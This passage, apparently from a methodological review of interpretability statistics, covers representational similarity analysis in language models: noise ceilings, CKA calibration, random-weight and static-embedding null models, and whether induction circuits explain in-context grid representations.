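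The other task was reading comprehension. A typical prompt said that Patricia was reading a book, Joseph was swimming, and Oliver was doing the same thing as Patricia, then asked what Oliver was doing. One hypothesis matrix grouped prompts by the activity in the correct answer, another by the person in the question, and a third by both. After Yousefi and colleagues added one worked example, the match improved significantly for all three hypotheses in Vicuna, and for the activity and combined hypotheses in Llama-2. The match with the combined hypothesis improved significantly in only one of the five Llama-2 layers when each layer was tested separately at the 1% level.

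They compared the correlations before and after with Fisher's z-transformation, which assumes independent observations. With 100 prompts, for instance, the test would treat all 4,950 pairwise distances as independent even though many share a prompt, so it probably overstates the significance. The three hypotheses also leave out the distracting activity, swimming in this example. If the match with swimming improved just as much, the worked example might have made every activity more prominent without helping the model select the right one.

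### Questions about shape and colour

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, August 2026) comes closer to the design needed here because it uses the same items in two contexts. Song, Lepori and Pavlick examined models that process an image as a series of tokens alongside the text. They made 36 images, one for each combination of six colours and six shapes. They paired each image with the question "What is the shape of this object?" and, separately, with the same question about colour. For each image, they averaged the states of the tokens that covered the object. They then computed a separate matrix of cosine similarities for each question at each layer.

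Of the 630 pairs of images, 90 share a shape and 90 share a colour. The shape hypothesis fitted the similarities better than the colour hypothesis under both questions, but when the question was about colour, the fit for shape fell and the fit for colour rose. Song and colleagues also subtracted one matrix from the other and found that images with different shapes became less similar under the shape question in layers 16, 19 and 22. The colour question had a subtler effect, around layers 25 and 28.

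They report no significance test for this analysis. One could correlate the difference between the two matrices with the shape hypothesis and then shuffle the labels of the 36 images. Even a significant result would apply only to these two wordings.

Cosine similarity could also make the fit for shape fall when the differences between images haven't changed. This would happen if the colour question added the same vector to every image's state, and that vector pointed partly along a direction that distinguishes shapes. Repeating the analysis with Euclidean distances would rule this out.

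Other experiments in the study make it unlikely that a uniform shift is the full explanation. Song and colleagues estimated a direction for each shape and colour from 1,000 images without text, then measured how far the states of objects in 5,000 images lay along these directions. Compared with an instruction to focus on colour, an instruction to focus on shape moved objects' states further along the direction of their own shape, and back along the directions of shapes that weren't in the image. A uniform shift would have had the same average effect along both kinds of direction. This control provides stronger evidence than the matrices do that the instruction changed how the model represented the objects.

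### CKA and the effect of dimension

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is another common way to compare two sets of states for the same items. Let $X$ and $Y$ have one row per item, and subtract each column's average. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA equals 1 if one set of states is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Subtracting the column averages removes each context's average state, so CKA misses a uniform shift just as separate distance matrices do.

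*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be high even for unrelated states. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the sum of their squared sample covariances over $n$ items has an expected value of $d_x d_y/(n-1)$, which grows with the number of dimensions. If these states are also normally distributed with $d$ dimensions each, their CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.80 for 1,024 items and 0.99 for the study's 40 questions. Real states usually vary in fewer directions, which lowers the CKA between unrelated states, but it can still be far from zero.

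CKA can give unrelated sets of states a high score because unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each item in both sets is then similar only to itself, and this shared pattern raises the score. RSA leaves out the comparison of each item with itself, and in simulations by Gröger and colleagues its average score for unrelated states stayed near zero. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also inflates any of these scores, and more so in deeper models.

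Their correction shuffles the items in one set, recomputes the score at least 200 times, and finds the threshold $\tau$ that only the top 5% of scores exceed, counting the real score among them. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the real score is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.5. When the score comes from the best pair of layers, each shuffle repeats the whole search over pairs.

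Gröger and colleagues used this method to recheck a 2024 claim that language and vision models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with matching text. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
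|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | overall geometry, without each item's similarity to itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | how many of an item's 10 nearest neighbours are the same | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in overall geometry mostly disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours remained. Unbiased CKA already corrects for dimension, so the search over layers probably caused most of its original trend. More capable models had more neighbours in common, but a version of CKA sensitive to the exact distances between close neighbours showed no similarity beyond chance for most pairs. All 204 pairs were still significantly similar by both kinds of measure, so the calibration doesn't show that the models' overall geometries are unrelated. A correlation of 0.45 also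 isn't zero, but it is hard to interpret because the pairs included only 12 language models.

This calibration tests whether two sets of states are related. In the expert and beginner study, the same model processes the same questions under both contexts, so the states are certain to be related. A more useful test is whether the expert and beginner matrices differ more than two beginner matrices built from different wordings. The agreement between those two beginner matrices also limits how well any hypothesis can fit.

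### Different features, similar matrices

Two models can have identical dissimilarity matrices without representing the same thing. Suppose a study uses two long mathematics questions and two short history questions. A model that represents only topic and a model that represents only length would arrange the four questions the same way.

Critics in neuroscience argue that this problem affects real research. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems that classify objects can easily reach high RSA scores. Researchers often describe networks with such scores as good models of human vision, although the networks fail to explain most psychological experiments on vision. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, say that the method has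 produced contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons between networks and primates. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* extends the criticism to interpretability research. It argues that standard similarity measures can't distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks that only produce the same overall output. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) adds that different distance measures pick out different mechanisms, and that nothing determines which is relevant.

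Defenders of RSA reply that it isn't meant to identify individual features. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the distance matrix omits what each neuron does by design. If the noise is equal in all directions, the matrix captures the information available to any linear readout, so two systems with the same matrix make the same distinctions available, whichever neurons carry them. This reply justifies using RSA to support claims about available information, but not claims about circuits.

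A linear readout also couldn't tell topic from length if the two coincide in the chosen questions. Including long and short questions on each topic would fix this. Lepori and McCoy offer a more modest defence. They say their hypotheses are almost certainly wrong in absolute terms and serve only to show which is closer to the truth. That comparative conclusion holds up better, provided the study includes the plausible rival hypotheses.

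A poor fit can also mislead, because squared distances give most weight to the features that spread the states furthest. A feature with three times the spread counts nine times as much. In the images used by Song and colleagues, shape fitted the similarities better than colour did, even when the question was about colour. A low score for colour therefore wouldn't show that the model no longer represented colour.

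## Estimating the noise ceiling

If a hypothesis matrix correlates at only 0.43 with the measured distances, the hypothesis may be poor, or the distances may vary so much between sets of wordings that even a correct hypothesis would score little higher. Researchers can tell these cases apart by estimating the noise ceiling, which is the score a correct hypothesis would be expected to get on such data. Nili and colleagues, who set out the usual procedure for brain recordings, recommend looking for a better hypothesis if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the experiment if the best one reaches a ceiling far below 1.

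### Upper and lower estimates

The procedure needs several replications, each with its own dissimilarity matrix. In brain research these are usually people. In the expert and beginner study they can be the 10 beginner wordings, each of which gives 780 distances between questions. With Pearson correlation, the steps are:

1. Standardise the 780 distances in each matrix to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
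2. For the upper estimate, average all 10 matrices, correlate each matrix with that average, and take the mean of the 10 correlations.
3. For the lower estimate, correlate each matrix with the average of the other nine, and again take the mean.

The average of the standardised matrices is the matrix that correlates best with them overall, so no hypothesis can beat the upper estimate on these data. Part of the average's score comes from noise, because each matrix is included in the average it is compared with. The lower estimate removes that advantage by leaving each matrix out of the average in turn. But nine noisy matrices give only an imperfect estimate of the true distances, so the lower estimate tends to fall below what a correct hypothesis would score.

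Suppose any two of the matrices correlate at 0.36 and their noise is independent. Each matrix then correlates with the true distances at $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.60$. The upper and lower estimates of this correlation are about 0.65 and 0.55 with 10 wordings, and about 0.72 and 0.48 with four. If the matrices were pure noise, the upper estimate with 10 wordings would still be about 0.32, while the lower one would be near zero. The lower estimate should therefore be clearly above zero before the researcher tests any hypothesis.

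The hypothesis's score should also be the mean of its correlations with the 10 separate matrices. Correlating it with the averaged matrix gives a higher score because averaging reduces noise. In this example, a hypothesis that correlates at only 0.65 with the true distances would score 0.60 against the averaged matrix and seem to have reached the ceiling, although its mean correlation with the separate matrices would be 0.39.

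### A split-half example

A researcher who prefers the averaged matrix can get a suitable ceiling from its split-half reliability. To compute this, the researcher splits the 10 wordings into two groups of five, averages the matrices in each group, and correlates the two averages. There are only 126 such splits, so the researcher can try them all and average the correlations.

Suppose the mean correlation is 0.60. This understates the reliability of the full average, because each half contains only five wordings. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the difference:

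$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{2 \times 0.60}{1 + 0.60} = 0.75.$$

About 75% of the variance in the averaged matrix is therefore repeatable, and the rest is noise. The highest expected correlation for a noise-free hypothesis is $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.866$. The observed 0.43 is about half of that, so noise explains little of the gap between 0.43 and a perfect correlation. The hypothesis accounts for only about a quarter of the repeatable variance.

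If the hypothesis matrix also comes from noisy data, the ceiling is $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two matrices. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) used this ceiling when comparing how 25 questionnaire items on depression and trauma relate to one another in people's speech and in their self-reports. The agreement was about half the ceiling.

A ceiling can also show that a lack of agreement is real. *The Illusion of Robustness* measured how much irrelevant context changed eight models' accuracy on each question. On one benchmark, the least reliable model had a split-half correlation of 0.60. If two models were both that unreliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between them would still appear as about 0.22. The observed correlations between models averaged 0.00, so sampling noise alone couldn't have hidden a substantial relationship.

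### What the correction assumes

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that both halves measure the same true distances with equal noise, and that the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other. Near-identical wordings share noise, so splitting them across the halves makes the estimated reliability too high. They belong in the same half, just as they belong in the same fold when computing a cross-validated distance.

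The upward bias of ordinary squared distances may be larger for some questions than for others. If so, those questions will look far from the rest in both halves, and the halves will agree partly because of noise. Computing cross-validated distances within each half avoids this.

The ceiling also assumes that noise in the data is unrelated to noise in the hypothesis. *The Illusion of Robustness* correlated a model's uncertainty about each question with how much its accuracy changed. On a log-odds scale, the correlation was 0.66 when both measures used the same trials, but 0.21 when they used separate trials, for which the ceiling was 0.43. A hypothesis matrix built from the same hidden states it is meant to explain could get an inflated score in the same way. The study describes this ceiling as approximate because the theory concerns Pearson correlations and it used rank correlations.

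### Choosing what to replicate

Rerunning a model on the same prompts would put both estimates of the noise ceiling at almost 1, so every hypothesis would seem to fall short because of its own errors. *COMPASS 2.0* uses a dash instead of a reliability value for sources without sampling noise, and the same convention would be sensible here.

Even when reruns vary, they support only a narrow claim. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs of a questionnaire. According to the paper, this shows that the same 25 models give stable answers, not that the results extend to new models.

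Neuroscientists also have to choose their replications. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* computes a ceiling over recording sessions instead of people. Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, measured reliability within and between participants separately, since distances can be repeatable in one person's brain without being shared by others. For language models there are at least five options:

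| Replication | What varies | What the ceiling measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | rounding | whether the computation repeats |
| Wordings | how the prompt expresses the context | how stable one model's distances are across wordings |
| Question samples | which questions follow the context | how far the distances depend on the chosen questions |
| Training seeds | random choices in training, such as the starting weights | how typical the distances are of one training recipe |
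| Different models | architecture, training data and size | how far models share the same distances |

Comparing matrices from different question samples requires rows that stay the same across samples, such as the 20 system prompts. If the rows are the questions themselves, the two matrices have no matching entries. The researcher can average each prompt's states over half the questions to build one matrix, build a second from the other half, and compare the two.

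### Training seeds and different models

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, trained small GPT-style models on an artificial language, using 10 random starts for each training objective. Distance matrices from different starts had mean correlations of about 0.71 for models trained to predict the next token and 0.76 to 0.78 for models trained to judge grammar. They then mapped where in the brain each model's distances matched those of people learning the language. These maps correlated at about 0.86 between starts for the prediction models, but only 0.11 to 0.13 for the grammar models. So a matrix can be fairly stable across starts while its relationship to other data is not, perhaps because that relationship depends on the part of the matrix that varies.

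*Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, may be the closest published example of a ceiling for a model's own states. It tested whether a model trained on one language and then on another kept traces of the first. Its maximum expected correlation was the agreement between models trained only on the second language from different random starts. This maximum suits comparisons between trained models, because both matrices contain variation from the random start. A hypothesis matrix without that variation could correlate more strongly with a model's matrix. For example, if the matrices from two random starts correlate at 0.71, the ceiling for the hypothesis is $\sqrt{0.71}$, or 0.84.

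A noise ceiling estimated across different models can be too low for a claim about one model. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared the similarities among 5,000 nouns in eight models. For each model, they averaged the similarity matrices of the other seven, much as in the lower estimate of the ceiling, but used this average as a baseline. A model's own choices of related words helped predict its hidden-state similarities beyond this baseline. Each model therefore seems to have repeatable structure that the others lack, although the average also combined all layers, which probably made it easier to improve on.

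The expert and beginner study concerns a single model, so wordings remain the right replications.

### Ceilings that describe human data

Studies that compare language models with the brain often report a noise ceiling, but it usually measures only how well the human participants agree with one another. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), each participant's ceiling is the correlation between that person's matrix and the average of the other participants' matrices. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses both upper and lower estimates of the ceiling, also computed across participants. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) estimates a ceiling of 0.909 for human ratings of abstract words by splitting the raters in half.

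None of these ceilings measures how stable the model's own distances are. If the human matrix has a reliability of 0.75 and the model's matrix has a reliability of 0.60 across wordings, the highest expected correlation between them is 0.67. A study that treats the model's matrix as noise-free would set the ceiling at 0.87 and count the difference against the model.

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) uses another measure that resembles a noise ceiling, but it splits the coordinates of the hidden states instead of the data. It builds one matrix from a random half of the coordinates and another from the rest, then correlates them. The score depends on the choice of axes. In one demonstration, rotating the states reduced the score from 0.903 to near zero, although the distances computed from all the coordinates were unchanged. Raju presents it as a different kind of reliability from a noise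 ceiling, and it can't replace one here.

### What raises the ceiling

Averaging more wordings raises the ceiling without any change in the model. For $k$ wordings, the general Spearman-Brown formula is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1},$$

where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a matrix from a single wording. In the split-half example, $\rho_1$ is about 0.23. The last column below shows the expected score of a hypothesis that correlates at 0.50 with the true distances.

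| Wordings averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The hypothesis's score is half the ceiling every time. Dividing scores by their ceilings therefore makes studies with different numbers of wordings easier to compare, unless the ceilings are so low that the ratios become unstable.

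Text that recurs in every replication also raises the ceiling. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that even very different representations tend to have positively correlated matrices, because nearly identical stimuli are similar in all of them. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found evidence of this in 16 language models. When both models in a pair read lists of made-up words with no sentence structure, their matrices still correlated at 0.31 on average.

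They also gave one model the original sentences and the other an altered version. Near the last layer, the correlation was 0.47 with no alteration, 0.44 with paraphrases and 0.22 with the words scrambled. But in the first layer, scrambled sentences agreed better with the originals than paraphrases did, which suggests that agreement in early layers comes largely from shared words.

This matters for the expert and beginner study because the same 40 questions follow every wording. Suppose the text of the questions contributes a variance of 96 to the distances in each matrix, and the wording contributes 4. Two beginner matrices will then correlate at 0.96, even if the context has no effect on the distances between questions. A ceiling based on that correlation would be very high, mostly because both matrices use the same questions.

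To study the effect of context, the researcher can subtract the beginner matrix from the expert matrix for each wording pair and compute the ceiling for these differences. Subtraction cancels the questions' contribution but leaves the noise from both matrices. If the context effect has a variance of 2 and the noise in each difference has a variance of 8, the differences from two wording pairs correlate at only $2/(2+8) = 0.20$. Averaging 10 pairs would raise the reliability to about 0.71 and the ceiling to 0.85.

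### Reaching the ceiling

A hypothesis that reaches the noise ceiling may still be wrong, and a lower ceiling is easier to reach. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, reaching the ceiling only means that we can't reject the hypothesis with the current data, and that finding any remaining faults would take more data.

More than one hypothesis can reach the noise ceiling. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data for 12 subjects from a known matrix and scored several candidate matrices with Spearman correlation. The true matrix fell within the ceiling range, but so did two simpler matrices that only sorted the images into categories, and both scored significantly higher than the true one. With Kendall's $\tau_A$, only the true matrix reached the range.

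Two hypotheses with identical matrices get the same score under any correlation measure, so either both reach the noise ceiling or neither does. For example, if a word appears in every expert wording but no beginner one, the hypothesis that representations differ by context has the same matrix as the hypothesis that they differ by the presence of that word.

A correlation below the ceiling is easier to interpret, but the shortfall has to be tested. For each wording, the researcher can subtract the lower estimate's correlation from the hypothesis's correlation, then test whether the 10 differences average below zero. The result generalizes to new wordings but not to questions beyond the 40 used. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a resampling method that generalizes to both new subjects and new stimuli, and reports that it is accurate with at least 20 subjects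 and 40 stimuli. If wordings are treated as subjects and questions as stimuli, the study has enough questions but only 10 of the 20 wordings it would need.

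## Testing whether a simpler computation gives the same pattern

In the expert and beginner study, the shift could exceed the paraphrase baseline, hold across wordings and questions, and pass a permutation test, yet still have a trivial cause. For example, attention might carry information about the word "expert" to the last token.

A computational null is a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as a model with random weights. The researcher runs the same analysis on the null and on the model being studied. If both give the same result, that result isn't evidence for the mechanism.

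### Models with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this idea into a significance test. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole analysis on copies of the model with random weights. The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test, with random models in place of shuffles. With twenty random models, it can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048.

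The paper reports the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random models for each. In the first, probes used BERT's average state for each of 1,000 sentences to predict whether film reviews were positive. Every layer did far better than guessing. The later layers showed an upward trend, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random models. This makes sense because even a random model gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews.

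The second task was to predict each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random models, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The relevant measure is therefore how much the trained model adds.

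The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's states. Here the null kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain.

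Beating the random layers isn't enough to support that conclusion, because random layers damage the embeddings. A trained last layer with an $R^2$ of 0.43 would beat 0.38 and still contain less readable geography than the embeddings did. The trained layers should have to beat both the random layers and the embeddings. The gap of 25 standard deviations also doesn't show that the gain is large, since even a small gain can span that many standard deviations when the random models all score nearly alike.

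### Which null answers which question

Different nulls remove different parts of the model, so the choice depends on the claim.

| Null | What it keeps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | the architecture and the prompt's tokens | whether training contributes to the result |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | the learned word vectors | whether the trained layers contribute |
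| One block random | the rest of the model | whether the result depends on that block |
| Partly trained model | whatever the model learned early | whether the result arose later in training |
| States rotated at random | all distances and angles | whether the result depends on particular coordinates |

Rotating the states takes little compute, but it can't test the size of a shift because it leaves every distance unchanged. It would test a claim that one particular coordinate responds to experts. Rotating the states while the model is running gives the later layers scrambled input, which tests whether they depend on the original directions.

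For the expert and beginner study, the most useful null model keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the layers. Random attention still mixes the system prompt's words into the last token, so this model should show a shift too. Its states may be on a very different scale, so the researcher should compare the ratio of context shift to paraphrase shift instead of raw distances. Suppose this ratio is 3 in the trained model and between 1.2 and 2.1 in 20 randomised ones. The trained layers then make the context stand out more than random mixing does, though they could still do so by amplifying the word "expert".

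### Word associations as a null

Comparing a trained model with random layers is a weak test of a claim about meaning, because the trained model could outperform them using simple associations between words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word embeddings as a stronger null. These give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear with. He averaged the word vectors to represent a sentence, which discards word order and involves no attention.

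He repeated four published analyses with these vectors in place of a language model's states:

| What the probe reads | Score with static vectors |
|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 |
| Year a historical figure died | $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57 |
| Pain, compared with fear and other controls | AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Which of 12 emotions a character feels | AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 |

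The emotion stories never named the emotion, to rule out an explanation based on words, but word choice could still explain the pattern because stories about grief share other vocabulary.

Language models still did clearly better on several tests. For places, the original study reported an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91 with Llama-2. But Barenholtz found that the advantage came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century, and no representation ordered them well within those groups. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles closed most of the gap, matching Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. This comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because each one already belongs to the right place or person, whereas the language model must identify the place or person from a name.

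The expert and beginner sentences would almost certainly fail this test, since their static averages differ too. The researcher can avoid the problem with pairs that use exactly the same words:

- "The user is an expert, not a beginner" and "The user is a beginner, not an expert"
- "The user is not a beginner but an expert" and "The user is not an expert but a beginner"

The static averages are identical within each pair, so they predict no shift. The true description comes first in one pair and last in the other, so a model that gave more weight to the most recent noun would shift in opposite directions for the two pairs. A shift in the same direction for both would be hard to explain unless the model processes "not" in some way.

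Nulls can also test the tools used in an analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on the interpretability of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On how well edits to the features changed a model's outputs, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A high score on these measures is therefore little evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. The results don't show that random features are as good as learned ones, because the rest of each autoencoder was still trained.

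### A grid that appears in context

A dispute about word grids shows that a simpler explanation can account for much of a pattern, and that it is hard to tell whether it accounts for all of it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They generated a list of words by moving at random from each word to one directly above, below or beside it, then gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid.

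After enough words, the model put most of its probability on valid next steps. Park and colleagues also averaged each word's states over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most. In a late layer, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. When the words were days of the week, placed on a ring in scrambled order, the usual weekly order stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the next two.

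They measured the geometry by adding up the squared distances between neighbouring words. This total reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this allows it to predict the next word.

They considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies neighbours it has already seen. They calculated how accuracy would rise if the model copied perfectly after seeing a word once or twice, and found that neither curve fitted the observed accuracy. But this rules out only perfect copying. A model that copied unreliably at first and improved with repetition could produce a different curve.

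### How an induction circuit solves the task

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argued that the model actually does this by copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had described attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again.

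The circuit needs two kinds of attention head. Suppose the text contains "apple bird" and later "apple" again:

1. A previous-token head, working at "bird", adds information to its state that the word before it was "apple".
2. When "apple" reappears, an induction head searches for earlier positions marked as coming after "apple". It finds "bird" and raises the probability that "bird" comes next.

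According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but the principle is the same. Every word in a random walk is followed by one of its neighbours on the grid, so copying any word that followed the current word earlier always gives a valid step, even if the model has no representation of the grid.

Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero during the grid task. To choose the heads, he gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again, ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the positions each role requires, and took the top ones.

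| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| 32 random other heads | about 0.85 | not reported |

Spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.19, because a word has three neighbours on average. Copying heads therefore account for much of the model's accuracy. In the row with 32 induction heads switched off, the grid remained but accuracy fell by more than half, so the grid also isn't sufficient for good predictions.

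With the top induction heads switched off, accuracy was still twice the chance level and kept rising with more text. This remaining accuracy is harder to interpret, because lower-ranked heads may have continued to copy or the model may have used another method. Random heads are also a lenient control, because previous-token heads probably serve many purposes and switching off 32 of them could disrupt much more than this task.

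### A square from four unrelated vectors

Arditi's explanation of the grid is that previous-token heads mix each word's state with the state of the word before it. In a random walk that word is always a neighbour, so averaging over many occurrences gives the word plus a blend of its neighbours. He imitated this by assigning the 16 words random vectors with 4,096 coordinates and applying one step:

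$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of word $i$'s neighbours. Before the step, the plot showed no structure. Afterwards it showed a clear grid.

A ring of four words is small enough to work out by hand. Give words 1 to 4 perpendicular vectors of length 1. Words 2 and 4 are the neighbours of word 1, and words 1 and 3 are the neighbours of word 2, so

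$$\tilde e_1 = e_1 + \tfrac12 e_2 + \tfrac12 e_4, \qquad \tilde e_2 = e_2 + \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac12 e_3.$$

Each new vector has a squared length of $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac32$. The dot product of $\tilde e_1$ and $\tilde e_2$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, so their cosine is $1/\tfrac32 = 2/3$. Words 1 and 3 are opposite each other and share both neighbours, so their vectors have a dot product of $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ and a cosine of 1/3.

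| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0 | 2/3 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Opposite words | 0 | 1/3 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The four words started equally far apart. After one step, they formed a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41. RSA would show a perfect match with a ring hypothesis, although the only operation was adding neighbours together.

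The model's individual states fit this account. Arditi plotted 200 of them and found that the state for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", where a mixture of the two words would fall.

Mixing also weakens the argument from timing. A previous-token head can mix neighbours as soon as two words appear, but an induction head has nothing to copy until a word repeats. We would therefore expect neighbours to move together before accuracy rises, even if the predictions don't depend on the geometry.

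### Why the grid appears late

Arditi acknowledges that the same reasoning creates a problem for his explanation. Previous-token heads are active from the start, so the grid should appear early, but it becomes clear only after many tokens. Averaging over more occurrences can't fully explain the delay either. Park and colleagues always used the latest 50 tokens, so beyond 50 tokens, a longer text didn't add occurrences to the average.

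Arditi points to a theory that might explain it, from *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* by Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025). They assume that the current word determines which earlier words a head attends to, as in an induction head, and that the head spreads its attention roughly in proportion to how often those words have appeared. They prove that each word's states then settle towards a single vector as the text grows. The maximum error at position $k$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so it falls by a factor of four between positions 100 and 1,600. Each further layer averages these vectors over neighbouring words again, which strengthens the grid.

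Repeated averaging is still a local process that requires no map, so the theory extends Arditi's explanation more than it contradicts it. But the theory takes the attention patterns as given. Yang, Tanaka and Hu report that their assumption covers more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

Arditi lists two other limits. A real attention head passes the previous state through a matrix that discards much of it, rather than adding it unchanged, and later layers transform the result further. He also studied only the 4 × 4 grid, where copying pairs of words is enough to succeed.

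### Whether the geometry affects predictions

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the grid is a pure by-product, in which case removing it should not reduce accuracy. Removing the three directions that held most of the grid from the model's states reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and also removing the grid directions reduced it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute.

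In a small earlier test, Park and colleagues changed the last word's state along the first two principal components to match another word's average. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 16% after a random change.

Both results show that the directions matter, but neither shows that the model uses them as a map. A state's position in the plot also indicates which word it belongs to. Removing those directions makes the words harder to tell apart, which would hamper copying. Moving the state for "apple" to the position of "sand" could make an induction head attend to what followed "sand".

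Ransome also found that the directions changed when he rearranged the same words on the grid. This supports the mixing account, because a word's new neighbours would shift its state in new directions.

### Evidence for copying and inference together

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers structure. They arranged the same 16 words on a grid and on a ring, and alternated between walks on the two. With equal amounts of each, the averaged representations showed both structures in perpendicular sets of directions. They say an induction circuit would instead produce a single blend of the two structures.

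Arditi's mixing rule can produce the same pattern, though. In one example, 16 words form a ring, and a second ring joins each word to the words five places away on the first. The words start with perpendicular vectors, and the rule mixes each vector with the average of its four neighbours. Plotting the words on the first two principal components then shows the second ring, and plotting them on the next two shows the first. Principal components are always perpendicular, so that part of the finding is uninformative. This example uses two rings instead of a grid and a ring, but it shows that a blend can contain two separate structures.

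Their measure of geometry is no clearer. Lower values should mean a better match with the ring, but the value rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew, and this rise is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076.

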